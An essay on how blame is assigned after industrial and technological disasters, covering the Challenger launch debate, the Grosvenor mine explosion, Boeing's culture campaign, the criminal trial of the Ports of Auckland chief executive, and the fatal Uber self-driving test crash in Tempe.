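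Desai's finding applies only partly to executives. A board that has just dismissed its chief executive may feel that it has dealt with the matter, as a hospital may after losing its worst surgeon. But Desai studied how failures were distributed, which may differ from how blame is distributed. If technicians skip valve tests at all ten chemical plants, the failures are spread out, even if an inquiry traces them to one executive's budget. Investigators who blame him have already looked for a common cause. Desai's warning seems to apply better when a board dismisses its chief executive within a week of the explosion, before anyone has compared the plants.

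### Safety after a chief executive leaves

Unlike a new surgeon, a new chief executive can change the budget, but there is very little evidence on whether replacing the chief executive makes workers safer. Researchers have studied how profits and share prices change when a chief executive leaves, but direct studies of injuries are hard to find, especially for cases where the board dismissed the executive over an accident. The study of childhood disasters compares different kinds of executives and does not follow one company through a change of executive.

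The closest evidence is on changes of owner. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* found that injury rates fell significantly at companies after private equity firms bought them. The drop is surprising because buyers usually finance such purchases with a lot of debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw linked to more injuries. One possible reason for the drop is that a company without public shareholders no longer has to meet a forecast every quarter. But a buyout can change the owners, the debts, the bonuses and the chief executive all at once, so it is hard to say which change reduced injuries.

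Even a direct study could easily mislead. Suppose a company that normally has 20 serious injuries a year has 30 through bad luck, and the board dismisses the chief executive. The next year the number will probably be close to 20 again, and the successor will appear to have cut injuries by a third without having done anything. Researchers could guard against this by comparing the company with others that had an equally bad year but kept their chief executives, much as the Hungarian study compared real changes with made-up ones.

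## What accident investigations found about senior decisions

Because disaster investigators can demand memos, emails and sworn testimony, they can sometimes establish what a manager knew on a particular evening, which injury statistics cannot show. People who have studied the same records can still disagree about whether the managers did wrong or the organization was working as it normally did. The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* led to a long dispute of this kind.

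### Misconduct or mistake?

The *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas burned through. The evening before, managers at Morton Thiokol had overruled their own engineers' objections to launching in the cold.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch flawed. It found that the people who made the decision did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, or about Thiokol's initial advice not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. They also did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected after its managers had changed their minds. The commission thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all this.

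Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* (2004) describes the impression that the commission's findings left. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, lower-level managers had apparently taken a risk they had been warned about and broken NASA's rules by hiding the dispute from their superiors. This made the middle managers look guilty, while senior officials could say that nobody had told them.

Vaughan began studying the launch because it seemed a good example of misconduct. She used over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, many of them with people who had never testified in public. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared three of the most controversial rule violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis, reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from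 1977 onwards, and concluded that the disaster was "mistake, not misconduct". Her conclusion is more credible because she had expected the opposite.

### How damage came to look normal

Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a 1998 article, explains how engineers and managers came to accept damage that nobody had planned for. At NASA, the normalization of deviance went roughly like this:

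1. The engineers predicted that the booster joints would work without damage. When they found damage after a flight, they treated it as an increased risk.
2. They looked for the cause, found something peculiar to that flight, and fixed it. Tests and calculations convinced them that the joint could tolerate such damage, so they reclassified it as an acceptable risk.
3. Most of the following flights came back without damage to the boosters, which seemed to prove them right.
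4. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and no longer with their original prediction. If it was a little worse, they did another analysis and accepted slightly more.
5. They presented each conclusion at NASA's formal reviews before launch. Senior officials questioned them hard, but the shuttle had 60 million parts and the officials depended on the engineers' own analysis, so they approved it.

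Concern about cost and schedule discouraged the engineers from stopping flights for the long tests they would have needed to understand the joint, without anyone having to decide that the schedule mattered more than the crew. NASA stopped flights over clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the O-ring damage seemed more ambiguous.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster also reassured people more than they should have. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

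On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold in a conference call without video. Thiokol's engineers had hurried to be ready before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and sent out charts they had not checked together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts and criticized the engineers' argument more harshly than usual. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer, and their managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be stopped.

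After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators charted O-ring damage against temperature for every launch and found a clear link. The engineers had the data all along, but nobody had thought to make that chart.

### The case against the amoral calculator

Vaughan uses the *Challenger* case to argue against the "amoral calculator" as a general theory of why organizations do harm. In this theory, managers break the law whenever they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty, so governments can stop them with heavier penalties. She points out that researchers had usually assumed the theory was true without testing it. When Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, he found that only two involved a careful weighing of pros and cons. Other researchers followed white-collar offenders for over ten years and found no sign that prison had deterred them from reoffending.

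She argues that people who regard a practice as normal don't expect a penalty for it, so a heavier penalty doesn't change their decision. She still writes that people "must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm", but thinks, like Sanders, that punishment alone leaves the next person in the job under the same pressures. Fines may add to those pressures by leaving the organization with less money.

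She also suggests that normalization may explain some famous cases of apparent calculation. Executives in the American electrical equipment industry fixed prices, which was common practice there. Ford officials priced a human life at $200,000 when they compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the cost of the expected deaths. They may have thought of this as ordinary business.

That may be so, but the price-fixers knew they were breaking the law, and Ford's officials had the expected deaths in writing. Normalization can therefore help explain the behaviour of guilty people as well as innocent ones. An investigator who finds that a practice had become normal still has to ask what the people in charge knew about it.

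### Who created the pressure?

Vaughan traces the pressure on the engineers to top NASA officials, Congress and the White House. To win approval for the shuttle, NASA's administrators had promised a reusable "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites. Keeping that promise required many flights a year. They handed more work to contractors, so many of NASA's own engineers spent their time on supervision and paperwork. They also promoted the agency by letting civilians fly.

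She found no intent to harm in these decisions either. But she suggests that regulators could require top administrators to match the organization's goals to its resources, and so hold them accountable for what their subordinates do, even without a "smoking gun" to prove them culpable. An administrator who promises more flights than the staff can safely prepare has failed in a duty, even if everyone below him follows the rules.

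However, NASA's leaders could not set their own budget. In *System Effects*, Vaughan criticizes the commission for blaming them for the overloaded schedule without mentioning the politicians who controlled the money. The leaders could have planned fewer flights, but they might then have lost the political support that kept the programme alive. That risk perhaps partly excuses them.

### Was "mistake" the right word?

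In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book on the Challenger launch, Robert Allinson (1998) argues that calling the decision a "mistake" makes it sound trivial and hides who was responsible for it. Much of his evidence comes from Vaughan's own book, which describes top officials deliberately weakening NASA's internal safety system, cutting the budget for safety staff, and ignoring a 1984 warning from the agency's own safety panel that the shuttle was not ready for routine operation. He doubts that anyone can call this ordinary office business.

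Allinson also objects that on the last evening the managers expected proof that the launch would fail, which the engineers could not give. He thinks the managers should have had to show that it was safe, since they wanted to risk seven lives. Vaughan argued in the book that the burden of proof moved to the engineers because they had departed from their earlier position. This explains why the demand for proof seemed natural to the people on the call. But the forecast was colder than for any earlier launch, so the engineers had a good reason to change their position, and Allinson is right that earlier approvals did not justify the demand.

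The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, made a similar point about the damaged seals. NASA's staff had been reassured by a safety margin of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety margin, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per launch, while NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. NASA's assessors had reached such figures by deciding that a failure was "remote" and then assigning a number to that word, a weakness anyone could have noticed before the accident.

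Allinson is less convincing when he treats the lack of an escape system as proof that NASA did not put safety first. An agency that always put safety first would never launch anything, as Dulac and colleagues pointed out. He also accuses Vaughan of relieving everyone of responsibility. Her book described the decision as unlikely to have gone any other way, but in an article published the same year as his review, she rejects the conclusion he draws from this.

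Allinson's best argument is that the middle managers should have told their superiors about the engineers' objections, even though Vaughan showed that the rules did not require it. He notes that senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known. People can follow every rule and still fail in a duty that comes with their job, so the managers may have been careless with other people's lives without being amoral calculators.

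Charles Perrow's complaint that talk of culture protects powerful people is also relevant to the *Challenger* disaster. Allinson notes that Perrow did not regard it as one of his "normal accidents". Engineers and managers at NASA and Thiokol shared much of the same culture, but only the managers could overrule the others. That difference in power is needed to explain why the launch went ahead over the engineers' objections, although culture may explain why their charts failed to persuade people.

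### After the managers had gone

After the *Challenger* accident, NASA transferred the managers it held responsible or let them retire early. According to Vaughan, it also changed its reviews, set up a new safety office and tracked problems more carefully. Seventeen years later it lost *Columbia*, after years of accepting damage from falling foam much as it had accepted damage to the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the *Challenger* accident.

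This is good evidence that removing a few middle managers was not enough. It is weaker evidence about removing executives, because these managers had not designed the shuttle programme or set its budget. NASA also changed so much else that nobody can isolate the effect of the departures. Vaughan warns that the accidents the reforms prevented are easy to overlook.

The *Columbia* investigators held the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters partly responsible. After Vaughan explained their findings to administrators at headquarters, two of them told her they had noticed that in each case an engineer had tried to prevent the accident but had backed down when managers resisted. They asked why NASA could not solve the problem by replacing those engineers.

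### A chief executive's expectation at Grosvenor

In 2020, methane exploded at the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland and seriously burned five workers. The mine belonged to Anglo American, a mining company based in London. Its senior managers believed they never sacrificed safety to production, according to a paper by Andrew Hopkins quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Grosvenor Fire Case Study*.

The mine used a machine that cut coal along a long underground face. The roof collapsed behind the machine, and methane gathered in the collapsed area, called the goaf. Wells drained the gas to the surface. The Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry's *Report Part II* (2021) concluded that the drainage could handle the gas from mining about 70,000 tonnes of coal a week in the area where the explosion happened. The budget was 100,000 tonnes a week. Methane reached 2.5% of the air, the level the mine had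 to report, 14 times in five weeks.

Tyler Mitchelson, the chief executive of Anglo's Australian coal business, told the Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry that the company had lowered the budget to 100,000 tonnes partly to keep gas at a level the mine could manage. He expected senior managers to slow production further when necessary, but they did not. In emails a few days before the explosion, the mine's leaders described the gas as close to unmanageable. One of them asked whether to reduce mining, but nobody pursued the question. The most senior manager on site wanted to "keep cutting" to get through unstable ground.

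The budget may have been reasonable at first, because the new area released more gas than the mine had predicted. It was harder to defend after a few weeks of high readings. The mine had also recorded 13 such readings in the previous area in 2019, and its own investigators had concluded that the drainage could not keep up with production. Mitchelson therefore had reason to check whether the managers were doing what he expected.

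It is less clear that slower production would have prevented this particular explosion. The Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry thought that resin injected to stabilize the rock had probably heated some coal until the coal ignited the gas. Production delays had increased the risk of coal heating up, and draining more methane can also increase it by drawing in oxygen. The board found that the high output repeatedly exposed workers to an unacceptable risk, but this does not prove that lower output would have prevented their burns.

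Hopkins (2022), in *Submission to the Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety*, blames the way Anglo was organized. Mine managers had to account for production every month, and their pay depended on it, but nobody held them to account in the same way for the risk of an explosion. Technical experts could only advise them. The head of technical services in Brisbane recommended three horizontal wells to drain a coal seam above the one being mined. The mine's management reduced this to two, then abandoned one partway and never started the other. Five people held the post of ventilation officer in 19 months. The head office in London checked how its mines managed catastrophic risks only once every three years.

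Hopkins recommends that technical staff report to more senior technical staff, and ultimately to a director who can take a dispute to the chief executive and the board of directors. The ventilation officer's promotion would then no longer depend on a manager with a production target. He also wants bonuses to depend partly on how often methane gets too high.

Under this explanation, even a conscientious chief executive could have believed that the mine would slow down, because Anglo had given nobody both the duty and the power to slow it. But somebody had designed that arrangement, and the chief executive could have asked for a count of high methane readings alongside the weekly tonnage. Whether Mitchelson deserves blame depends on which of those readings he saw and what he did about them.

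Hopkins was not neutral. He had been appointed to the inquiry but withdrew after Anglo complained about an interview he gave after the explosion, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2020). However, the board of inquiry also found that the mine had abandoned its plans to drain the upper seam, so readers do not have to rely on Hopkins for that point.

### A new chief executive at Boeing

Boeing's new chief executive had to decide what to do about failures that began before he arrived. Poor engineering design had caused two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft to crash in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board, and in 2024 a manufacturing defect caused part of the fuselage to blow off a third. The chief executive blamed the company's culture. In early 2025 he set up a working group to write new values, including trust, ownership, and safety and quality, and told employees that "changing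 our culture starts with each of us".

In *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, Hopkins (2025) argues that the approach is misdirected. Leaders can rarely change adults' values by asking them to, he says, but they can change what people do by changing who reports to whom, what the company measures and what it rewards. If Boeing wants quality, it needs enough inspectors, and they should answer to a senior quality manager rather than to the local manager whose deliveries they might delay.

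He proposes a reporting system in which an employee's written concern would go automatically to a supervisor, a more senior manager and a central safety office whose head reports to the chief executive. The supervisor would have to reply, and everyone who received the concern would see the reply. Every three months, each site would give $1,000 or more to the person whose report had been the most useful. Nobody would be punished for making a report or for being named in one.

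After the *Columbia* accident, NASA had tried something closer to the Boeing campaign, hiring consultants to transform its culture within three years. The consultants surveyed the staff, 40% of whom replied, then trained managers to listen and encouraged engineers to speak up. Vaughan objected that this left the schedule pressure and the distribution of power unchanged. Managers may therefore still have been able to ignore engineers who spoke up.

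Boeing's chief executive resembles the new school principal in the experiment by Zemba and colleagues, because he took over after the harm was done. Holding him culpable for the crashes would be proxy blame. But he has a duty to reduce the risk of another crash, and only he and the board can move inspectors out of the local managers' control. If he tells every employee to change but leaves the inspectors under those managers, he gives employees responsibility for something they can't control. He would then be partly responsible for the arrangement, even though he inherited it.

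Hopkins bases his proposal on research into organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, but he has not tested it at Boeing, and the company's history is a reason for caution. After the two crashes, Boeing created a central safety team and made its engineers report to a chief engineer, a change that Hopkins cited with approval in 2022. The reform did not make the company safe, since the fuselage panel blew out in 2024. That was a manufacturing defect, though, so the reform may have improved design without reaching the factory.

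### What case studies miss

Hopkins supports his account of Grosvenor with three other disasters: BP's oil well blowout in 2010, the two Boeing crashes, and the collapse of a dam at one of Vale's Brazilian mines in 2019. At each company, technical staff had answered to business managers. But he also says many large companies are organized this way. If 80% of them were, and the structure made no difference to safety, three disasters picked at random would still all come from such companies about half the time. To show that the structure is dangerous, researchers would also have to count the companies that have it but did not have a disaster.

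BP's accident record after its reform is similarly hard to interpret. The company moved its engineers out of the business managers' control and, by 2022, had gone 12 years without another major accident. But if BP would have averaged one a decade had it not reformed, it would have had about a 30% chance of going 12 years without one.

Investigators also get more evidence about some levels of an organization than others. At Grosvenor, company executives and mine managers did not testify at the hearings about the explosion, because they might have incriminated themselves. Hopkins complained that the inquiry had chosen not to investigate the organizational causes, according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *New Hopkins book aimed at CEOs* (2022). The inquiry's first report did, however, have a chapter on corporate governance. The *Challenger* commission had collected the documents about the boosters, so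 Vaughan could follow the engineers' reasoning from flight to flight, but she probably had much less evidence of what top administrators said to each other about budgets. When an investigator finds no bad executive, it may be partly because the records are about other people.

Similar decisions that ended well are the hardest to find. At Grosvenor, the work area mined before the two already mentioned had produced 32 high methane readings by May 2018, and the inquiry's findings don't suggest that any of them led to an explosion. Anyone who studies only the last few weeks before the 2020 accident could easily believe it was inevitable.

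Hopkins's advice on measuring risk suggests a better comparison. Air traffic controllers record every case in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, though these aircraft hardly ever collide. Sensors in coal mines similarly record high methane automatically. Researchers could compare mines whose managers slowed production after a high reading with mines whose managers carried on, including all those that never exploded.

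## The trial of a port's chief executive

Tony Gibson, chief executive of Ports of Auckland from 2011 to 2021, faced a seven-week criminal trial in 2024 over a death at the port. Unlike the senior managers at Grosvenor, who did not testify about the explosion there, he chose to testify, and prosecutors cross-examined him. Sidney Dekker gave evidence in his defence. The trial judge, and later an appeal judge, had to decide how much Gibson should have known and done as chief executive.

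### A death on the night shift

The trial judge, Bonnar (2024), describes the accident in *Maritime New Zealand v Anthony Michael Gibson*. In the early hours of 30 August 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, 31, was working on a container ship as a lasher, a stevedore who fastens containers to the deck with metal bars. The day shift had unfastened some containers by mistake. Kalati and his partner asked the foreman on the ship whether to fasten them again, and he told them to, although a crane was unloading the containers next to them. The crane lifted two containers, and a third came up with them at one corner because one lock was still closed. The lock then broke, and the third container fell sideways and crushed Kalati.

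It would have been easy to blame someone on the ship. The port required workers to stay at least three container widths, about 7.3 metres, from a working crane. According to the appeal judge, Gault (2026), in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, the foreman knew the rule and knew where the crane was. Kalati and his partner were also working apart, though the port required lashers to work in pairs.

Six layers of management separated the ship from Gibson: ship supervisors, shift operations managers, two senior shift managers, the manager of stevedoring, a senior manager for the terminal, and a general manager for the container business. A board of eight directors was above Gibson. The company employed about 650 people, including some 250 stevedores.

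The company pleaded guilty to two charges. It admitted that it had not set clear exclusion zones around cranes, trained people properly to work near them, or checked whether they followed the rules. It also admitted removing a supervisor's job during the pandemic without properly assessing the risk.

Maritime New Zealand, the regulator, charged Gibson separately. It alleged that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the port had, and used, suitable resources and processes to guard against falling loads, or to verify that it did. For the first allegation, prosecutors pointed to the exclusion zones and to how lashers and crane operators coordinated their work.

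### A duty to find out

The charges came under section 44 of New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. Parliament passed the Act after an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010. Under the previous law, a company's officers were liable for its offence only if they had directed, authorised, agreed to or taken part in the failure, so an officer who had never asked about a danger had a good chance of avoiding liability. The royal commission on the disaster thought this law was inadequate for making directors and executives play their part in safety, and a government taskforce recommended copying Australia's law.

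Section 44 introduced officer due diligence, which requires directors and senior executives to take reasonable steps to ensure that their organization meets its safety duties. These steps include understanding the organization's hazards, making sure it has and uses suitable processes, getting information about incidents to people who respond to it, and verifying that all this happens. The standard is what a reasonable officer would have done in the same circumstances, given the business and the officer's position.

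An officer's duty is more limited than the company's. A company must keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and it can fail even if its chief executive did everything that could reasonably be expected. The prosecution therefore had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Gibson himself had failed in his duty, but not that he intended the failure or knew about it.

An officer commits this offence if his failure exposes workers to a risk of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt, so Gibson would have been just as guilty if the container had missed Kalati. But according to Maritime NZ's *Judge Finds Former CEO Guilty Of HSWA Charge In Relation To*, the regulator took the case after considering the harm, the port's compliance history and the public interest. Judges must also take a death into account when they set the fine. An equally careless chief executive whose workers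 had not been harmed would probably never have stood trial.

### What the experts told the court

The defence called Dekker and Craig Marriott, a safety consultant. The prosecution called Roger Kahler, an engineer who has investigated thousands of accidents, and a specialist in port safety. *Case review* (Lill, 2025) quotes much of Dekker, Marriott and Kahler's testimony. Lill was once a lawyer for one of the defendants, but the quotations come from the court record.

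Kahler described the chief executive's job as "to systematise health and safety in an organisation". He expected Gibson to have systems that sent enough information upwards to assure him that people were not going to get killed, but did not expect him to know how to lash a container, or even to know every operating rule.

Dekker told the court that audits are limited in how well they show leaders where a company is drifting into failure, and can even act as decoys. For example, if an auditor tells a company to concentrate on its subcontractors, it might spend its limited resources on them while something worse develops elsewhere. He also cited research suggesting that construction companies with very few recorded injuries have more deaths, perhaps because workers hide their injuries. Leading indicators, which measure precautions such as safety observations instead of counting injuries, also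 had unresolved problems in 2020.

The port's history resembles his example. In 2018 the accounting firm KPMG recommended that the port manage contractors better, make clear which executives were accountable for what, and give the board better safety figures. The board told its executives to prioritize contractor management, and progress on the other two recommendations was slow.

Dekker's evidence helps Gibson because it suggests that a conscientious executive could receive reassuring reports about a dangerous port. But it also suggests that an executive should not be satisfied with such reports. Dekker said that a leader would need to do more to learn whether safety activities were effective, such as talking to others in the industry and to the regulator. The prosecution ended up relying on his evidence too, as Gault notes. In Lill's extracts, Dekker discusses how leaders can learn of danger,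 not whether they deserve blame for it.

Both sides agreed that a company must understand "work as done", which means how people really do a job rather than how managers imagine it. Researchers in Dekker's tradition often use this idea to defend workers who break unrealistic procedures. In Auckland, prosecutors used it to argue that the chief executive should have had a way to find out how lashers worked at night.

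Marriott wanted a clear separation between a chief executive's actions as an officer and as a manager. Otherwise, he said, the chief executive becomes "an individual proxy for the organisation". He was worried about the law, whereas the experiments on proxy blame concerned people's instincts, but the danger is similar. If due diligence covers everything a chief executive manages, a court could treat any failure by the company as the chief executive's own.

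### What Gibson could have known

Gibson did not knowingly trade safety for profit. Gault accepted that Gibson never limited the resources available for safety. When Gibson saw lashers handling locks on containers that hung over the wharf, he started looking for a safer method, and the port installed platforms for the work. Even Kahler thought Gibson would be at the terminal at 2 a.m. if he believed there was a safety problem.

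But he did not know that lashers on the night shift often worked alone and stood close to containers as the crane lowered them. They did this to reach their breaks sooner, and newcomers copied them to avoid seeming slow. The rule about cranes did not appear in the lashers' training manual, and workers understood it differently. One lasher said he had never heard of it before the accident, though he later accepted that his training had covered it.

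Dekker suggested that evidence from a handful of lashers could not show how widespread the rule-breaking was. That is a fair statistical point, and Gault thought Bonnar had perhaps gone too far in calling the rule-breaking a "culture". But a shift operations manager had also seen people cutting corners on both shifts, more often at night.

The stronger evidence against Gibson concerns what he could have learned before Kalati died:

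- In August 2018 a vehicle for moving containers tipped over and killed its driver. The port had earlier retrained its drivers, which reduced the number of tipping alarms, but then it stopped monitoring the alarms and they returned to their old level. A trainer had made that decision, and Gibson agreed that somebody should have told him.
- In March 2019 a report to the board on handling loads included figures for incidents and rule-breaking. It warned that the figures probably did not reflect what was really happening, because staff reported too little.
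- In 2019 Mick Lander, the manager of stevedoring, proposed giving every crew a coach, which would have made it possible to observe the work around the clock. His superiors refused without consulting Gibson. Gibson supported a small trial of the idea, but the port did not continue it, and it declined a second proposal in mid-2020. Bonnar concluded that Gibson must have known about the second one.
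- The trainers who observed lashers worked mostly during the day, although half of the port's work took place at night.

Gibson did not learn from any of this that lashers were breaking the crane rule, and Gault accepted that Gibson did not know. But it did show that the port was bad at noticing what its workers were doing.

Gibson's best evidence was a report he made to the board in June 2020. In it he recorded 13 observations of lashers by day and 8 by night during May, and announced a programme of surprise checks at night. He was therefore not ignoring the night shift. But in his reports he gave the board the number of observations without saying how often the lashers had followed the rules.

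Soon after Kalati's death, the port banned workers from any part of a ship where a crane was working. It marked the entrances with cones, and later with signs. Such a cheap remedy makes the earlier inaction look foolish, though hindsight bias probably exaggerates this. Bonnar acknowledged the risk of hindsight bias, but said people had known for many years about the danger of suspended loads and the need for barriers. He also pointed out that Gibson had discussed electronic barriers with the board in 2016. This discussion shows that Gibson understood the danger, but it is weaker evidence that he should have thought of cones.

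### The pandemic change

In November 2024 Bonnar convicted Gibson over the exclusion zones and his failure to verify them. He found in Gibson's favour on the coordination of lashers and crane operators, which had changed during the pandemic. This finding helps test whether Gibson was convicted as a proxy for the company, because the company had already admitted its own failures over the same change.

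Before the pandemic, a supervisor called the lash leading hand directed up to 24 lashers around a ship and radioed their positions to the foremen and crane operators. In March 2020 the port divided its workers into separate groups to limit infection. It did not have enough lash leading hands for every group, so it gave their duties to the foremen who guided the cranes. Lander's team wrote the plan in one evening, after several days of discussion, using a company template that had no question about new safety risks. The foreman on duty when Kalati died had never trained as a lash leading hand, and he told investigators he had found the combined job dangerous.

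But Lander had thought the change made supervision safer, because each foreman would have only two lashers on the ship at a time. Some workers had doubts, but nobody produced evidence that they had reached senior management. There was also no reliable evidence that the port managed such changes worse than the rest of the industry. Bonnar could not be sure that a reasonable chief executive would have done more. If Bonnar had simply transferred the company's guilt to Gibson, he would have found against Gibson on this point as well.

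In February 2025 Bonnar fined Gibson NZ$130,000, out of a possible NZ$300,000, and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards the cost of the prosecution.

### Was he convicted as a proxy?

On appeal, Gibson's lawyers argued that he had become a proxy for the port and that the prosecution had blamed him for all the port's failings. Gault dismissed the appeal on 31 March 2026 but accepted several of the principles it relied on. He wrote that courts must take care not to treat a senior officer as a proxy for the company. The company's failures were background and proved nothing against Gibson by themselves. Section 44 does not allow a court to attribute them to him. A chief executive may also rely on expert staff when it is reasonable to do so.

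The lawyers also objected that Bonnar had called Gibson "ultimately" responsible for safety, although the board had ultimate oversight. Gault replied that Gibson had said much the same in evidence, and that Bonnar had elsewhere said more precisely that Gibson had overall responsibility among the executives. The board's duty did not remove Gibson's, which answers the worry that every executive could avoid blame by pointing to someone higher up.

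Gault then considered what further steps a reasonable chief executive would have taken. He thought Gibson should have asked for better measures of whether the crane rule worked, asked why Lander's plan was making no progress, and recognized that the port's exclusion zones were inadequate and acted on it. Gibson could have taken these steps from his office, without knowing how to lash a container.

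This reasoning avoids most of the objection that blaming executives repeats the mistake of blaming operators. Gibson had the authority to get the training manual and the trainers' hours changed, and more than a year to do it, while a new lasher on the night shift had no say over either. The judges examined how Gibson had used that authority.

The conviction is harder to defend under the substitution test. Marriott and the chair of the port's board suggested that Gibson was doing at least as much for safety as any comparable executive in New Zealand. The prosecution offered no evidence of what other ports' chief executives did. Bonnar held that common practice cannot be a complete defence, since a whole industry may be careless. Gault agreed, but thought Bonnar had been too quick to discount evidence of common practice. He still upheld the conviction, because an expert like Kahler could say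 what a reasonable chief executive would have done.

Kahler's standard may have been right, but a typical replacement for Gibson might have done no better. That partly excuses Gibson, since Gault accepted that New Zealand's executives were still learning how to manage critical risks. Kahler himself seemed to accept that the accident might not have happened with another six months of progress.

Hindsight may also have affected the verdict. Kahler reviewed documents after the accident without interviewing the port's managers, and he and both judges knew that a man had died. The judges reminded themselves to guard against hindsight, but in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment a similar reminder made no significant difference. Documents from before the accident are better protection, because they were written without knowledge of the outcome. The report of March 2019 contains an admission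 that the port's figures were unreliable, and it was written more than a year before the accident.

Proxy blame could also have influenced the regulator's choice of defendant. Maritime New Zealand charged no director and no other manager, not even those who had turned down Lander's plan. One of its reasons for prosecuting was the port's compliance history, which was the company's record rather than Gibson's own. Two stevedores died in Gibson's ten years there. Bonnar cites a national rate of one death a year for every 5,000 stevedores. At that rate, a port with 250 stevedores would have about a 10% chance of two or more deaths in ten years. The deaths suggest that the port was more dangerous than average, but they could also have been bad luck.

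Gault thought Gibson's failure was more than a minor departure from the standard, but he found no wilful blindness and did not call the failure grossly negligent. He also thought Bonnar had somewhat overstated Gibson's culpability, though not by enough to change the fine. The two judgments therefore support moderate blame for failing to find out, but not for knowingly risking anyone's life.

### Will personal liability make ports safer?

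Maritime New Zealand hoped the verdict would help to prevent future tragedies (RNZ, 2024), but it is too early to tell whether it will. According to Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive*, no New Zealand court had previously convicted an officer of a large company of breaching the duty.

Counting deaths will not settle the question soon. New Zealand's ports had averaged 1.8 deaths a year over ten years, or nine every five years. If the risk stayed the same, chance alone would still produce five or fewer deaths in the next five years about 12% of the time, so a fall to five would be weak evidence of improvement. Other changes, such as automation, could also reduce deaths.

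The threat of a fine can't have much effect on an executive who thinks he is already doing enough, as Gibson apparently did. The case might still help by showing executives what the law expects. Maritime NZ planned to discuss with the Institute of Directors and the workplace safety regulator whether lessons from the case could guide other officers. An executive who reads the judgments would learn to ask what safety observations found, not only how many there were.

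It is also uncertain whether personal liability makes people hide bad news. The law gives executives a reason to look for it, since Gibson's ignorance did not protect him from liability. Gault also agreed that letting a chief executive avoid responsibility by staying remote from operations would defeat the Act's purpose. But both judges used the candid warning in the March 2019 report against Gibson. The next manager to write such a report may leave the warning out, or a lawyer may suggest leaving it out.

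None of the ten managers who reported directly to Gibson gave evidence, so the court never heard why the port twice turned down Lander's plan. Bonnar did not need to know the reason to convict Gibson, but anyone trying to keep other good proposals from stalling would want to know it. By the time of the conviction, the port had already reorganized the crews as Lander wanted and closed off the areas where cranes were working.

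## Who was blamed in incidents at AI companies

In Auckland the regulator prosecuted a chief executive, but prosecutors in Arizona charged the woman in the driver's seat after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. They decided against charging Uber, which was testing the car. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the street, and the company parted with its chief executive and nine other executives.

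Both companies were running AI systems on public roads, but the blame fell on low-level staff at one and senior staff at the other. Whether the right people were blamed depends on what each person controlled, what they knew, and whether someone else in the same job would have done the same (the substitution test).

### The operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo was approaching at about 45 mph, controlled by software Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

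The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents for the US government. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the last seconds went like this:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The software detected Herzberg about 350 feet away. It kept changing its mind about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it ignored where she had been before. It therefore never worked out that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.
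- **1.2 seconds:** The software registered that a collision was imminent. The engineers had made it wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over.
- **0.2 seconds:** The wait ended, but braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the engineers had not allowed the software to brake hard just to soften one.
- **0.02 seconds:** Vasquez, who had looked up about a second before the impact, began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

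The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and a television show was streaming to her account the whole time.

Prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone, which was on the passenger seat, and that she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone. The NTSB had concluded that her personal phone distracted her. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

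The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, although Uber also required operators to record unusual events on a tablet, which sometimes meant looking away. The tablet's data show that she was not using it just before the crash, so this second job does not excuse her. But until a few months earlier, Uber had put a second person in the car to do the recording.

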